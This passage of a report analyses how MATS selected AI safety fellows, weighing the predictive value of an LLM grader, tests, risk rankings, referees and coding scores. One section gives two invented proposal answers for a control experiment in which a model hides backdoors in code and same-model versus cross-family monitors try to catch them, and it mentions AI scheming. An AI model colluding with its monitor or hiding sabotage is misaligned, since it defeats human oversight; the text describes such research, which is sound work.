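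Running one model 22 times wouldn't replace 22 graders. Repeated runs share the same biases, so the average would be more stable but not much more accurate.

### How well MATS's model matched the streams

The language model that rated applicants against streams in summer 2026 worked from the first-stage application materials, not from answers to the streams' own questions. MATS compared its recommendations with the streams' choices for 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a stream that the person applied to:

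| Recommendation | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

MATS reports that the model recommended 97.7% of the people whom streams later ranked. But it recommended advancing 91% of all pairs, so picking at random at the same rate would have included 91% of the people ranked. In seven streams, it did not advise against anyone.

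The difference between "strong" and "lean" was more useful, because streams were almost three times as likely to rank someone with a strong recommendation. Treating the four labels as a score gives an AUC of about 0.64, which is too low to be a reliable guide. The true figure could be lower, because the streams saw the recommendations before choosing and may have followed some of them.

Streams mostly did not rank the applicants that the model had advised them to reject, but one stream ranked three of its 11. Those three were half of all the model's mistakes of this kind.

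The model might have been more helpful if MATS had limited how many people it could recommend. Baig and colleagues similarly told their model grader that most proposals should get a 1 or a 2.

### Streams look for different things

Mentors disagree partly because their needs differ. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups Empirical streams by subject and estimates how each grade affected an applicant's chance of being ranked. A positive number in the table means that a higher grade made an applicant more likely to be ranked, holding the other grades constant. Each number is the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation increase in the grade, so a value of 1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

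| Grade | Interpretability (8 streams) | Dangerous capabilities (11 streams) | Control and oversight (13 streams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Software engineering | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | 1.16 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Soft skills | 0.21 | −0.43 | 0.46 |

Streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, seem to put little weight on mathematics, while interpretability streams value it highly. Control and oversight streams favor software engineering and soft skills. The page's commentary calls the effect of mathematics for control streams strongly negative, but the table gives a small positive number. Each group ranked only 41 to 60 people and the page gives no margins of error, so only the largest differences deserve much trust.

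The evidence for differences between individual streams is weaker. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the order in which 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants with the order of those applicants' composite scores. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, and MATS concluded that streams vary substantially. But most streams ranked fewer than a dozen people, so the correlations would vary widely by chance. If the rankings had been unrelated to the composite, the correlations would have had a standard deviation of about 0.41, close to the actual 0.42. The average correlation was only 0.15, so the composite was little help in predicting how streams ordered the applicants they had chosen.

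When mentors want different skills, averaging their grades would hide information that a program needs. An applicant with excellent mathematics and average software engineering might get a middling average but be the best choice for an interpretability project. MATS suggests giving streams an extra score for their type of research alongside the composite, though the weights for that score would be rough because MATS has data from only one cohort to base them on.

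## Do good answers go with being chosen and with doing good research?

Streams decide which applicants to rank before anyone has seen them work in the program, so an answer could help someone get chosen without predicting how well they will do research. For summer 2026, MATS has published figures on how scores on the research-taste test and the policy writing test relate to being ranked, but not on how they relate to fellows' later work. The evidence on performance therefore comes from other scores in earlier cohorts.

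### The research-taste test and the streams' choices

The 393 Empirical applicants who took the research-taste test include 24 whom MATS flagged for misusing AI. MATS placed the other 369 at four levels:

| Level | Takers | Heard from at least one stream | Ranked by at least one stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 42 | 26 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 108 | 49 | 28% |
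| Near expectations | 91 | 50 | 19 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 21 | 6 | 12% |

Applicants at the top level were about four times as likely to be ranked as those at the bottom, and the share ranked fell with each lower level. But few people reached the top level, so a program that selected only from that level would have excluded 77 of the 103 test takers whom streams ranked, including three of the flagged applicants. Removing only the two lower levels would have excluded 141 people, 25 of whom streams had ranked.

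The scores of ranked and unranked takers overlap a lot. Ranked takers averaged 54.2 and unranked takers 50.4, according to MATS. A quarter of the ranked takers scored below 49.9, lower than a typical unranked taker.

The test's AUC for predicting who would be ranked was 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), and the composite score's AUC in the same group was 0.624 (0.557 to 0.690). One exercise about a fictional scenario therefore did about as well as a score based on an applicant's experience and skills. The comparison slightly favors the test, because MATS had already used the composite to remove many weak applicants, which makes the composite look less useful among those who remained. But the test's AUC would be somewhat higher without the flagged applicants, because they had high scores and streams rarely ranked them.

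The rank correlation between the test and the composite was only 0.03, so people with strong applications did about as well on the test as people with weaker ones. Because the test's AUC was above the 0.5 expected from noise, the test seems to measure something that streams care about and the composite doesn't capture.

### How much the test adds

Using both scores should therefore work better than using one. To see how much better, suppose that each score is normally distributed among ranked applicants and among unranked applicants, with the same spread in both groups. Let *d* be the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. Then:

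AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. The test's AUC corresponds to a *d* of 0.48 and the composite's to 0.45. If the two scores are unrelated within each group, their best combination has a *d* of √(0.48² + 0.45²), or 0.66, and an AUC of 0.68.

The actual figure was close to this. MATS found that adding the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, a gain of 0.045. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so it just includes zero. The test still added more than the other signals MATS tried, such as the coding test, which raised the AUC by 0.011.

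At 0.669, the combined score would still put a ranked and an unranked applicant in the wrong order about a third of the time. The score is useful for deciding whose application to read first, but much too inaccurate for making offers.

A longer test of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. The correlation between its two parts was 0.64, and if they are two halves of one measurement, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the whole test a reliability of 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.78. Removing the measurement error would raise *d* from 0.48 to 0.48/√0.78, or about 0.54, and the AUC only to 0.65. Most of the disagreement between the test and the streams must have other causes, such as the different skills mentors want.

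Because of this overlap, the test could also be shorter. The first part alone had the same AUC as the whole test (0.634), and the second part alone had an AUC of 0.607. MATS suggested using only one part to save applicants' time.

### Why being ranked is an imperfect yardstick

Streams may have seen applicants' scores before choosing. MATS writes of the flagged applicants that streams "looked past the score when there was evidence of AI misuse", which suggests that mentors could see both the scores and that evidence. If mentors ranked applicants partly by their test results, the AUC measures mentors' trust in the test as well as its accuracy.

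Among applicants who heard from a stream, streams ranked 62% of those at the top score level and 29% of those at the bottom, so higher scores still went with success after mentors had shown interest. Interviews may have confirmed the test results, or mentors may have kept the scores in mind throughout. MATS could tell these explanations apart by hiding the scores from some streams until they had submitted their lists.

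Test takers were partly self-selected, because streams decided whether to use the test and applicants decided which streams to try. Takers had an average composite of 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the 398 Empirical applicants at the same stage who didn't take the test, and streams ranked 26% of takers and 11% of the others. Applicants who tried many streams were also more likely to apply to one that used the test, and they had more chances of being ranked.

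MATS concludes that the AUC is too high as a result. That may be right, but the AUC could instead be too low. Applicants with no interest in this kind of exercise could avoid it, so the sample may be missing people who would have done very badly. If so, a test that everyone had to take would separate applicants better. The outcome also counts a test-taker as ranked if any stream chose them, including streams that never used the test, which probably weakens the link between test scores and being ranked.

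In the winter 2027 process, mentors won't decide who takes a test, which removes some of these problems. But if MATS cuts low scorers before applicants choose streams, no stream can rank them, and the test will seem to predict rankings well for the same reason the composite did in summer 2026.

### The policy writing test

Streams ranked 16 of the 82 applicants who took the policy writing test. Ranked and unranked applicants had the same average score (3.2) and the same median (3.5), but the commentary beneath the table claims that ranked applicants scored visibly higher.

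MATS reports an AUC of 0.533 for the written policy test, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.378 to 0.685. The interval is so wide that the test could be as good as the research-taste test, or it could favor the wrong people. So the result gives no reason to rely on the test, but it doesn't show that written policy exercises are useless.

Past experience was much more clearly associated with being ranked in these tracks. The research-skills grade had an AUC of 0.790 among 423 applicants, though this group was broader than the 82 test-takers and included many people who never reached a stream. Streams ranked none of the 91 applicants whose research-skills grade was 2 or lower. MATS looked for cases where good writing had made up for a weak record and found none, but it doesn't report how many of the 91 reached the writing test, so most of them may never have taken it.

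### A coding test that went with selection but not performance

Mentors' ratings of fellows make it possible to check whether the things that get applicants chosen also go with good work. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* makes this check for a standard coding test that applicants to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 took:

| Cohort | AUC for selection | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with ratings |
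|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Coding test scores correlated more strongly with selection than research-taste test scores did, but people with higher coding scores didn't get better ratings. A program that looked only at selection would have thought the coding test was one of its best tools.

MATS concludes that the test selects for something that doesn't matter once people are in the program, and recommends giving it less weight. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because mentors rated only people MATS had admitted. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), a paper on research grants, explains this problem with an argument by Lindner and Nakamura. If a funder compares reviewers' scores with later citations only among the grants it funded, it can't tell whether the scores predict success, because it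 has no results for most low-scoring applications and the few it funded are not typical. Funders also often renegotiate projects after reviewers have scored them.

Similarly, a fellow who gets in despite a poor coding score probably has another strength, which may earn good ratings. The cohort 8.0 figures fit this explanation. The coding score's correlation was −0.33 with both mission alignment and knowledge of AI safety, but only −0.12 with domain skill and −0.08 with research execution. Fellows with weaker coding scores may have got in because they knew more about AI safety or cared more about it.

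Admitting only a narrow range of people also shrinks correlations. Let *r* be the correlation between a score and later performance among all applicants, and let *u* be the standard deviation of the score among those admitted, divided by its standard deviation among everyone. The correlation among those admitted is then:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If a program admitted the top 6% on one test, *u* would be about 0.38. A very useful test, with a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants, would then have a correlation of only 0.16 among fellows. With 60 fellows, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.09 to 0.40, so the test could easily look worthless. MATS didn't select on a single test, so the real effect is smaller, but low correlations among fellows are still weak evidence against any test.

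### Application features and mentors' ratings

Nobody has published a comparison of research-taste scores with fellows' performance. MATS did its analysis in May 2026, before the summer program began, so it had no mentor ratings for that cohort. The program was due to end in August, so mentors may have rated the fellows since.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports the nearest substitute, a separate model for each of the three earlier cohorts that predicts a fellow's average rating from their application. It measures each model's success by R², the share of the variation in ratings that the model accounts for.

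R² rises whenever a model gets more predictors, even useless ones. With *p* useless predictors and *n* fellows, it averages *p*/(*n* − 1). The models seem to have had five predictors in cohort 7.0 (coding score, education and three counts of skills at different levels). The later cohorts had four more, which were scores from a central review. On that assumption, the adjusted figures below allow for the number of predictors:

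| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² expected from useless predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

According to the page's commentary, R² is below 0.25 in every cohort, but two of the three figures are higher. The adjusted figures are all below 0.25, but MATS didn't make this adjustment. The numbers of fellows are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives the same R² values but lists 37, 58 and 55 fellows. With the smaller numbers, the adjusted figures for the first two cohorts would be even lower.

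None of the predictors was a grade for a research proposal, critique or prediction. The closest was the central-review score for research independence. The other three central-review scores were for publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. MATS found that research independence looked meaningful in both cohorts that had the score, but didn't calculate margins of error.

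In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four review scores alone had an R² of 0.16 among 86 fellows from cohort 8.0 and 0.18 among 59 from cohort 9.0. Adjusting for the number of predictors reduces both to about 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. That is fairly good for a group that had already passed a strict selection.

People assigned those scores. A language model's counts of each fellow's skills at three levels of experience had an R² of only 0.05 and 0.06, not much more than useless predictors would get. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to its newer process, because it didn't run the full summer 2026 rubric on the older applications. Still, the result gives some support to having a person judge how independently an applicant has worked.

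No application could predict these ratings perfectly, because the ratings contain errors of their own. If two mentors who knew a fellow's work equally well would give ratings with a correlation of 0.5, then even a perfect measure of the fellow's ability would have an R² of 0.5. Ratings also don't vary much. Half of the fellows in cohort 9.0 had averages between 6.75 and 8.25 out of 10, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

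For summer 2026, MATS had one outside measure, a five-hour research-engineering task designed without reference to the MATS rubric. A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI gave the task to its applicants. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between task scores and the composite among 87 people, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. Everyone who took the task had already passed several rounds of selection, so this result is weak evidence of the composite's value for the whole pool. The page doesn't compare the task with the research-taste test, and an engineering task would be a poor check on whether someone chooses good experiments anyway.

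### Do good research plans go with good results?

The research plans that fellows write during the program are the closest thing MATS has to graded answers to a proposal question, with later results to compare them with. Their scores were only weakly related to mentors' ratings, and MATS found even weaker rank correlations with publications:

| Cohort | Mentors' ratings | Having published | Number of publications |
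|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correlations with ratings come from cohorts of 72, 98 and 86 fellows. Each could be due to chance, but all three are positive. Their average, weighted by cohort size, is about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. Fellows with better plans may have done slightly better work, as judged by their mentors, but the link is too weak to help much in choosing between two people.

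The fall from 0.23 to 0.06 may not mean much either, because the cohorts' margins of error overlap. MATS changed the plan and its rubric for cohort 9.0, and suggests the new rubric may reward something mentors don't, such as reducing risk from AI rather than doing research well.

None of the correlations with publications is distinguishable from zero, and each comes from 76 to 100 fellows. That rules out a strong link in these groups but not a modest one. Publication is also a poor measure for recent fellows, because someone with an excellent plan may not have finished the paper yet. When MATS counted, about six months after cohort 9.0's program, only 12 of its 87 fellows had a publication, compared with 57 of 96 from cohort 8.0.

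These results are discouraging for proposal questions, but they don't apply directly to applications. Fellows write their plans with weeks of access to a mentor, who may have supplied the project and corrected the worst mistakes. Such help would make the plans more alike and less informative about the fellows who wrote them. An applicant's answer, written before any mentoring, might reveal more, but it is also shorter, and the applicant may know less about the topic. The MATS data can't separate these effects.

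Past publications seem to be a better predictor of future ones. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for models that predict which fellows will publish, and in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most. The models covered between 21 and 87 fellows each, and MATS measured their accuracy on the same fellows it used to build them. A model with several predictors can fit coincidences in a group of 21, and MATS expects lower AUCs for new fellows. Most newcomers lack a publication record, and no one has tested whether a good answer to a research question can replace it.

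### What the summer 2026 cohort could still show

Fellows who started in June 2026 offer an unusually good chance to test this. Streams could ignore the research-taste test that year, and they ranked 25 people from its two lower levels. If some of those people joined the program, mentors will have worked with fellows with a wide range of scores. In later cohorts, MATS may have removed people at those levels before any stream saw them.

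However, if test takers received offers at the same rate as other ranked applicants, only about 70 of them could have become fellows. A study of 70 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least 0.33, and the link between the test and performance is probably weaker than that. MATS would need to combine several cohorts, or admit a few low scorers each round to keep a wide range of scores.

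It would also need a better outcome measure. Mentors now rate fellows on four qualities, none of which is research taste, and their ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. Mentors who hadn't seen the test scores could instead judge how well each fellow chose experiments and decided when to abandon an idea.

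## Do the questions reward knowing how the field already frames its problems?

An applicant can also impress a mentor by sounding like a colleague. People who work in AI safety share a vocabulary, a list of open problems and a set of threat models (accounts of how AI could cause serious harm). Applicants who know this framing have an advantage over equally able newcomers, though part of that advantage comes from knowledge that a mentor would want a fellow to have.

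### One experiment in two vocabularies

Here are two invented answers to the same proposal question. The author of one has spent a year reading about AI control:

> Untrusted monitoring is a leading control protocol, but it depends on the monitor not colluding with the policy. Even without scheming, two copies of a model may share blind spots, and current safety cases don't account for this. I would have the policy insert backdoors, then compare catch rates for a same-model monitor and a cross-family monitor at a 5% audit budget. A much higher catch rate for the cross-family monitor would favor cross-family monitoring.

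The author of the other builds fraud-detection models at a bank and has never read a paper on AI safety:

> Companies use one copy of a language model to check code that another copy wrote. Both copies learned from the same data, so they may overlook the same flaws, just as similar classifiers make the same errors. I would ask a model to hide security flaws in programs. A second copy of that model and another company's model that is equally good at finding ordinary bugs would each flag the 5% of programs that looked most suspicious. If the other company's model caught many more of the hidden flaws, I would advise companies not to let a model check itself.

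The experiments are almost identical. In the insider's answer, the "policy" is the model that does the work, and "untrusted monitoring" means using another model, which might itself be dangerous, to watch it. "Scheming" means secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate, and a "safety case" is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. A grader who sees these terms used correctly learns that the applicant has read some of the literature.

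But the banker's experiment is slightly better, because it uses two checkers that are equally good at finding ordinary bugs. Without that condition, the other company's model might catch more flaws just because it is better at reading code. A grader who found the insider's vocabulary reassuring could easily miss this advantage.

The insider probably also knows which problems the field considers open, and whether anyone has already compared monitors in this way. The banker might propose a question that researchers settled two years ago. A mentor has good reason to care about this knowledge, though a fellow can learn much of it in the first few weeks.

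But people in the field don't agree on the list of open problems. A commenter called Jeremy complained under the LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS had replaced mentors working on the real problems with mentors working on "useless but easy problems". He later called his comment "a bit cruel" and praised how MATS is run, but still thought most of the field had its priorities wrong.

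Outsiders may also know things that insiders don't. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Someone who knew the older work could recognize an old idea that an insider would think was new.

The two applicants also expect different things from future AI. The insider treats shared blind spots as a problem that remains "even without scheming", which implies that scheming is the main worry. The banker worries about ordinary mistakes in code that companies use now. A grader who expects future models to conspire against their overseers may think the banker has missed the point, while one who doubts this may prefer the banker's answer. In the TASTE study, the most common reason graders disagreed was that they expected different things from AI or from the proposed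 experiments.

### The question about ranking risks

The most direct evidence that sharing the field's framing helps comes from the summer 2026 MATS application. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* doesn't give the list of risks, the reference order or the scoring formula.

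Suppose the reference order for such a question is loss of control over AI, engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, mass unemployment and biased decisions. Suppose also that an applicant's score is the percentage of the ten possible pairs they put in the same order. Someone who swaps only the first two risks gets 90. Someone who studies discrimination and moves biased decisions to the top, leaving the rest in order, gets 60, however good their reasons are.

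MATS divided 2,199 applicants into fifths by their scores. The last column below is calculated from the two before it:

| Fifth | Average score | Heard from at least one stream | Ranked by at least one stream | Share ranked among those who heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
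| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

How well applicants put some risks in order predicted whom the streams ranked, with an AUC of 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688). People who scored in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked as people in the lowest. Among the 791 Empirical applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.612 (0.562 to 0.661), almost as high as the research-taste test's 0.634, although fewer people took that test and they had stronger applications on average.

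MATS's own figures don't support its conclusion that most of the effect arose because low scorers didn't reach the streams. Applicants in the highest fifth were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to hear from a stream, and also about twice as likely to be ranked once they had. About half of the fourfold difference therefore appeared after a stream had shown interest. Among applicants who reached the streams, the AUC also kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

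The score would still make a poor filter, because rejecting everyone in the two lowest fifths would have excluded about 40 of the 189 people that streams ranked.

It is also unclear whether the score measures research ability at all. Mentors who share the field's view of the risks may prefer applicants who share it too, and that preference alone would produce a high AUC. MATS recommends keeping the score as a quick screen but warns against trusting it blindly.

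### Time in the field, referees and relevant experience

Applicants' involvement in AI safety barely predicted selection, at least as MATS measured it. The application form asked which kinds of engagement people had, such as courses, research programs and work with organizations. The number they ticked had an AUC of 0.525 (0.501 to 0.547), where 0.5 is chance. If applicants succeeded mainly by spending time among insiders, that number should have predicted selection well.

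The number of courses and programs is a poor measure of depth, since one demanding fellowship counts the same as one short course. MATS can't easily check which courses or programs mattered, because a fault in the form showed many applicants the wrong follow-up questions.

Length of involvement did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.597 (0.549 to 0.646). Only 1,235 people gave an answer that MATS could convert into years, so the comparison is mostly among people who already had some involvement and provides little evidence about how complete newcomers did.

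These weak results are some evidence that the risk-ranking score doesn't just measure time spent in the field. But newcomers can learn what people in the field worry about in a few evenings of reading, so the results don't show that the score measures understanding.

Referees were more clearly linked to selection. Streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* That comparison exaggerates the difference because MATS asked for references only in the second stage, so "everyone else" includes people who had already dropped out. Among applicants with at least one reference on record, streams ranked 8.9% of those without a safety referee, so applicants with one were about twice as likely to be ranked. Still, about three-quarters of ranked applicants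 had no safety referee.

Streams ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI, which was below average. This group probably includes many people changing careers, whom MATS says it wants to attract. They may have had weaker research records, or mentors may have found their referees' opinions harder to interpret.

A referee from the field can help because mentors trust people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for his own team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to assess someone he already knows than a stranger. Relying on familiar people could make selection less fair but also more accurate, because a safety researcher who has supervised an applicant may know exactly which skills a mentor needs. MATS found that references from safety organizations were modestly linked with mentors' later ratings of fellows,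 but other parts of the application accounted for most of the link.

The composite score's 0.60 multiplier for distant experience also favors people already close to the field. An astronomer with the top research-skills grade of 4 would count as 2.4, less than someone with a grade of 3 and directly relevant experience.

When MATS tried other multipliers on 480 Empirical applicants, the best raised the AUC by less than 0.01 for predicting who would be ranked. MATS concluded it had no reason to change the existing ones. But for distant experience it tried only values between 0.4 and 0.7, so it never tested removing the discount. All 480 had reached the streams, so the sample leaves out many applicants whom the discount had kept below the bar. MATS also judged the multipliers by how well they predicted the streams' choices, so if streams undervalue outsiders, a formula that fits those choices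 will undervalue them too.

None of these measures separates knowing the field's wording from understanding its ideas. One applicant might match the reference order after studying the arguments for months, and another after skimming a few posts and remembering which risk came first. A low score could come from someone who has never thought about the subject or from someone who knows the arguments well and rejects one of them. A safety researcher's recommendation may reflect excellent work or a friendship, and relevant experience gives people both skills and the right words for describing them.

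MATS already has nearly 2,000 applicants' explanations of their top three choices of risk. Graders could score these explanations without seeing the reference order, and MATS could then check whether, among applicants with the same ranking score, those with better explanations were more likely to succeed. If they weren't, the streams were probably responding to agreement rather than understanding.

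### Should programs select for understanding of the risks?

Some people in the field think programs don't select hard enough for knowledge of how the field frames its problems. In the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote that the program's standards had risen with every cohort for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had become worse. He claimed that by the end of a program, half of participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk".

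Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He accepted that fellows probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier, but he thought this was good. He also said mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had improved. Habryka suspected ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted people with machine-learning skills and little else.

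The ratings don't clearly support either of them. MATS found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0. But ratings can stay level while mentors change what they look for, so this doesn't rule out the decline Habryka described.

A participant in cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 gave a more mixed account in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Some people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about the dangers of AI, but most were very concerned. In an informal poll, a significant minority had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. Another commenter suggested that the cohorts would have changed even if selection hadn't, because people with a long interest in AI safety had mostly applied to the early rounds.

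The strongest argument for selecting on motivation is that a program can't tell people where to work once it ends, and companies that build powerful AI pay well for the skills it teaches. In the same comments, a person who helped MIRI with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 described the participant whose mind the workshops most obviously changed. The participant had seemed uninterested in AI safety and left saying they wanted to work on it, but a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable.

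This story also shows how little a program can learn from a statement of concern. The participant would presumably have answered questions about motivation well at the end of the workshop.

A fellow who understands how a project is supposed to reduce risk is also more likely to notice during the work if it no longer would. A critic of MATS recalled that a third to a half of the projects in cohort 5.0 were about interpretability. The critic worried that strong engineers without the background to judge this work would trust a few senior researchers about its value. The critic's opinion of MATS improved after the program moved away from this concentration on interpretability.

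People on the other side say useful work doesn't require believing in extreme risk, because a good tool for alignment research works just as well if someone built it out of curiosity or professional pride. Some also say senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mainly needs people who can run experiments. According to Kidd, most MATS mentors care more about this ability, and even the technical mentors whom Habryka admires mostly think people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

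Habryka and those who agree with him answer that curiosity and pride are just as good reasons to help build more powerful AI. The disagreement partly depends on what a fellowship is for. A mentor who needs a collaborator for three months can ignore the fellow's opinions about catastrophe, but a program that aims to train the field's future leaders has more reason to care about those opinions.

Some programs are open about wanting people who share their concern. MIRI wrote in its announcement of a 2026 technical governance fellowship that "strong applicants care deeply about existential risk". This is reasonable, since one of the fellowship's main goals is to find full-time staff. MATS's autumn 2026 page lists strong motivation to contribute to AI safety as a main requirement, but calls earlier experience in the field ["helpful but not required"]. In its guide to getting into the program,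 MATS nevertheless advises people to connect with the alignment community before they apply.

The questions could also select people who all make the same mistakes. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming with attempts half a century ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk but raises the concern that a small group of people with similar expectations writes most of the papers on it. If application questions favor people with those expectations, each new cohort will contain fewer people likely to challenge them.

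An applicant can explain an argument well without accepting it, so grading the explanation is fairer than grading agreement. Grading this way would also suit a mentor in the same debate who cared less about whether applicants worry about extinction than about whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works.

### How easily can people prepare?

The participant from cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 proposed a short test of understanding, taken without the internet or a language model. Applicants would answer questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power, or why something smarter than people might or might not be dangerous. Another person in the debate supported testing for motivation in principle but thought these questions would be easy to game.

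The questions seem to reward knowing how the field already frames its problems. A ban on outside help stops people from looking up answers during the test, but the standard arguments are public and anyone can memorize them beforehand. The ban may still exclude people who have never thought about the subject.

A question that only records an opinion is even easier to prepare for. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants understand the arguments about AI risk. If 80% of them closely match the expected ranking of risks, and 30% of the others do, then 32 of the 50 close matches (64%) come from people who understand. If the expected ranking became widely known, and everyone who understands matched it along with 90% of the others, only 40 of the 94 close matches (43%) would come from people who understand. That is barely more than their 40% share of all applicants.

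In arguing against expanding too quickly, Habryka made the related point that when a field attracts many people and turns most of them away, some will try to distort the signals it uses to judge them. The same reasoning suggests that a test of belief will attract insincere answers if enough people want the places.

### Reducing the insider's advantage

MATS encouraged people to read its track pages before applying for autumn 2026, since the pages describe the research agendas and what mentors want. This helps newcomers learn what the field cares about, but it doesn't give all applicants the same knowledge. A program could go further by putting two pages of background in the question itself.

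For the experiment on model checkers, the background could explain why companies use one model to watch another, define the main terms and list what researchers have already tried. It could also tell applicants to assume that future models may deliberately hide sabotage. Applicants who doubted this could then answer on the same terms as those who believed it, and graders would know not to reward either opinion.

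People who know the field would still read the background faster and see more in it. The answers would probably also become more alike, since everyone would start from the same two pages, and a mentor hoping for unexpected ideas would get fewer of them.

SPAR advises applicants to name particular papers or topics that guide their interests, and to explain how the results of an experiment would advance AI safety. This favors people who have read the literature, but newcomers can learn from it in advance what mentors will look for.

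A program could measure how much technical vocabulary affects scores before trying to remove that effect. It could take 50 answers, rewrite each in plain language without changing the idea, and give the two versions to different graders. If the difference between two graders' scores for the same idea has a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a five-point scale, the average difference over 50 ideas would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. The program would then usually detect an advantage for technical wording of slightly more than half a point. If it found one, it could ask everyone to write without technical terms, as Evan Hubinger did for his summary question.

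A question can test the same reasoning in an invented setting that no applicant knows. For example, it could ask, "A town has two inspectors check every bridge. Both trained under the same teacher. Each rarely finds a crack that the other missed, and the mayor concludes that the bridges are safe. What would you do before believing this?" A good answer might be to send both inspectors, and a third trained elsewhere, to bridges with known cracks. This is the same idea as the experiment on model checkers, and neither the banker nor the insider has an obvious advantage.

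The nanobot scenario in MATS's research-taste test may work like this, but MATS doesn't say why it used an invented setting. It may have wanted to reduce the insiders' advantage, or just to set a problem whose answer nobody could look up.

MATS found almost no relationship between the test scores and the composite, which gives more credit for directly relevant experience. This suggests that the test doesn't favor insiders, but the evidence is weak because only people who had reached the streams took it. A better check would compare test scores with the same people's risk-ranking scores and years of involvement. MATS has these figures but hasn't reported the comparison.

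Invented problems don't reveal everything mentors may need to know about an applicant. The bridge question can't show whether an applicant knows how to hide a flaw in a program or how long the experiment would take. It works better as an early check on reasoning than as a replacement for a stream's own questions.

A program can ask applicants to argue against a position that people in the field hold. Vivek Hebbar asked for loopholes in Yudkowsky's arguments, and Hubinger asked which argument in his own paper was most likely to be wrong. These questions are hard for someone who has only memorized the standard view, and they let applicants who reject it say so without losing marks.

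Insiders keep some of their advantage because they know the usual objections as well as the usual arguments. Graders may also be harsher when an answer attacks something they believe. Cooper and colleagues' raters sometimes managed to set such beliefs aside, but they had hours to discuss their scores.

The risk-ranking question would be easy to adapt. After ranking the risks, applicants could write 150 words making the best case for moving their lowest risk to the top. Graders would judge whether someone who held that view would recognize the answer as a fair statement of their reasons. The applicant who studies discrimination would have to argue for worrying about whichever risk they had put last, and the applicant who had copied the expected order would have to explain why someone might reject it. Grading the answers would take far longer than comparing two lists, so a program would probably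 have to save this question for a later stage.

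## What do the answers show now that language models can write them?

An applicant who doesn't know the field's vocabulary can get both the vocabulary and a research idea from a language model in seconds. Graders can therefore no longer assume that an applicant who submits a fluent proposal spent hours reading and thinking.

### How many MATS answers a detector flagged

MATS generally barred its summer 2026 applicants from submitting model-written text. It then ran their answers through Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (a person wrote it) to 1 (a model very likely wrote it). Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyze, 772 (37%) had at least one answer scoring 0.9 or more.

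The table below combines the two questions in each track and the two writing samples that some applicants sent:

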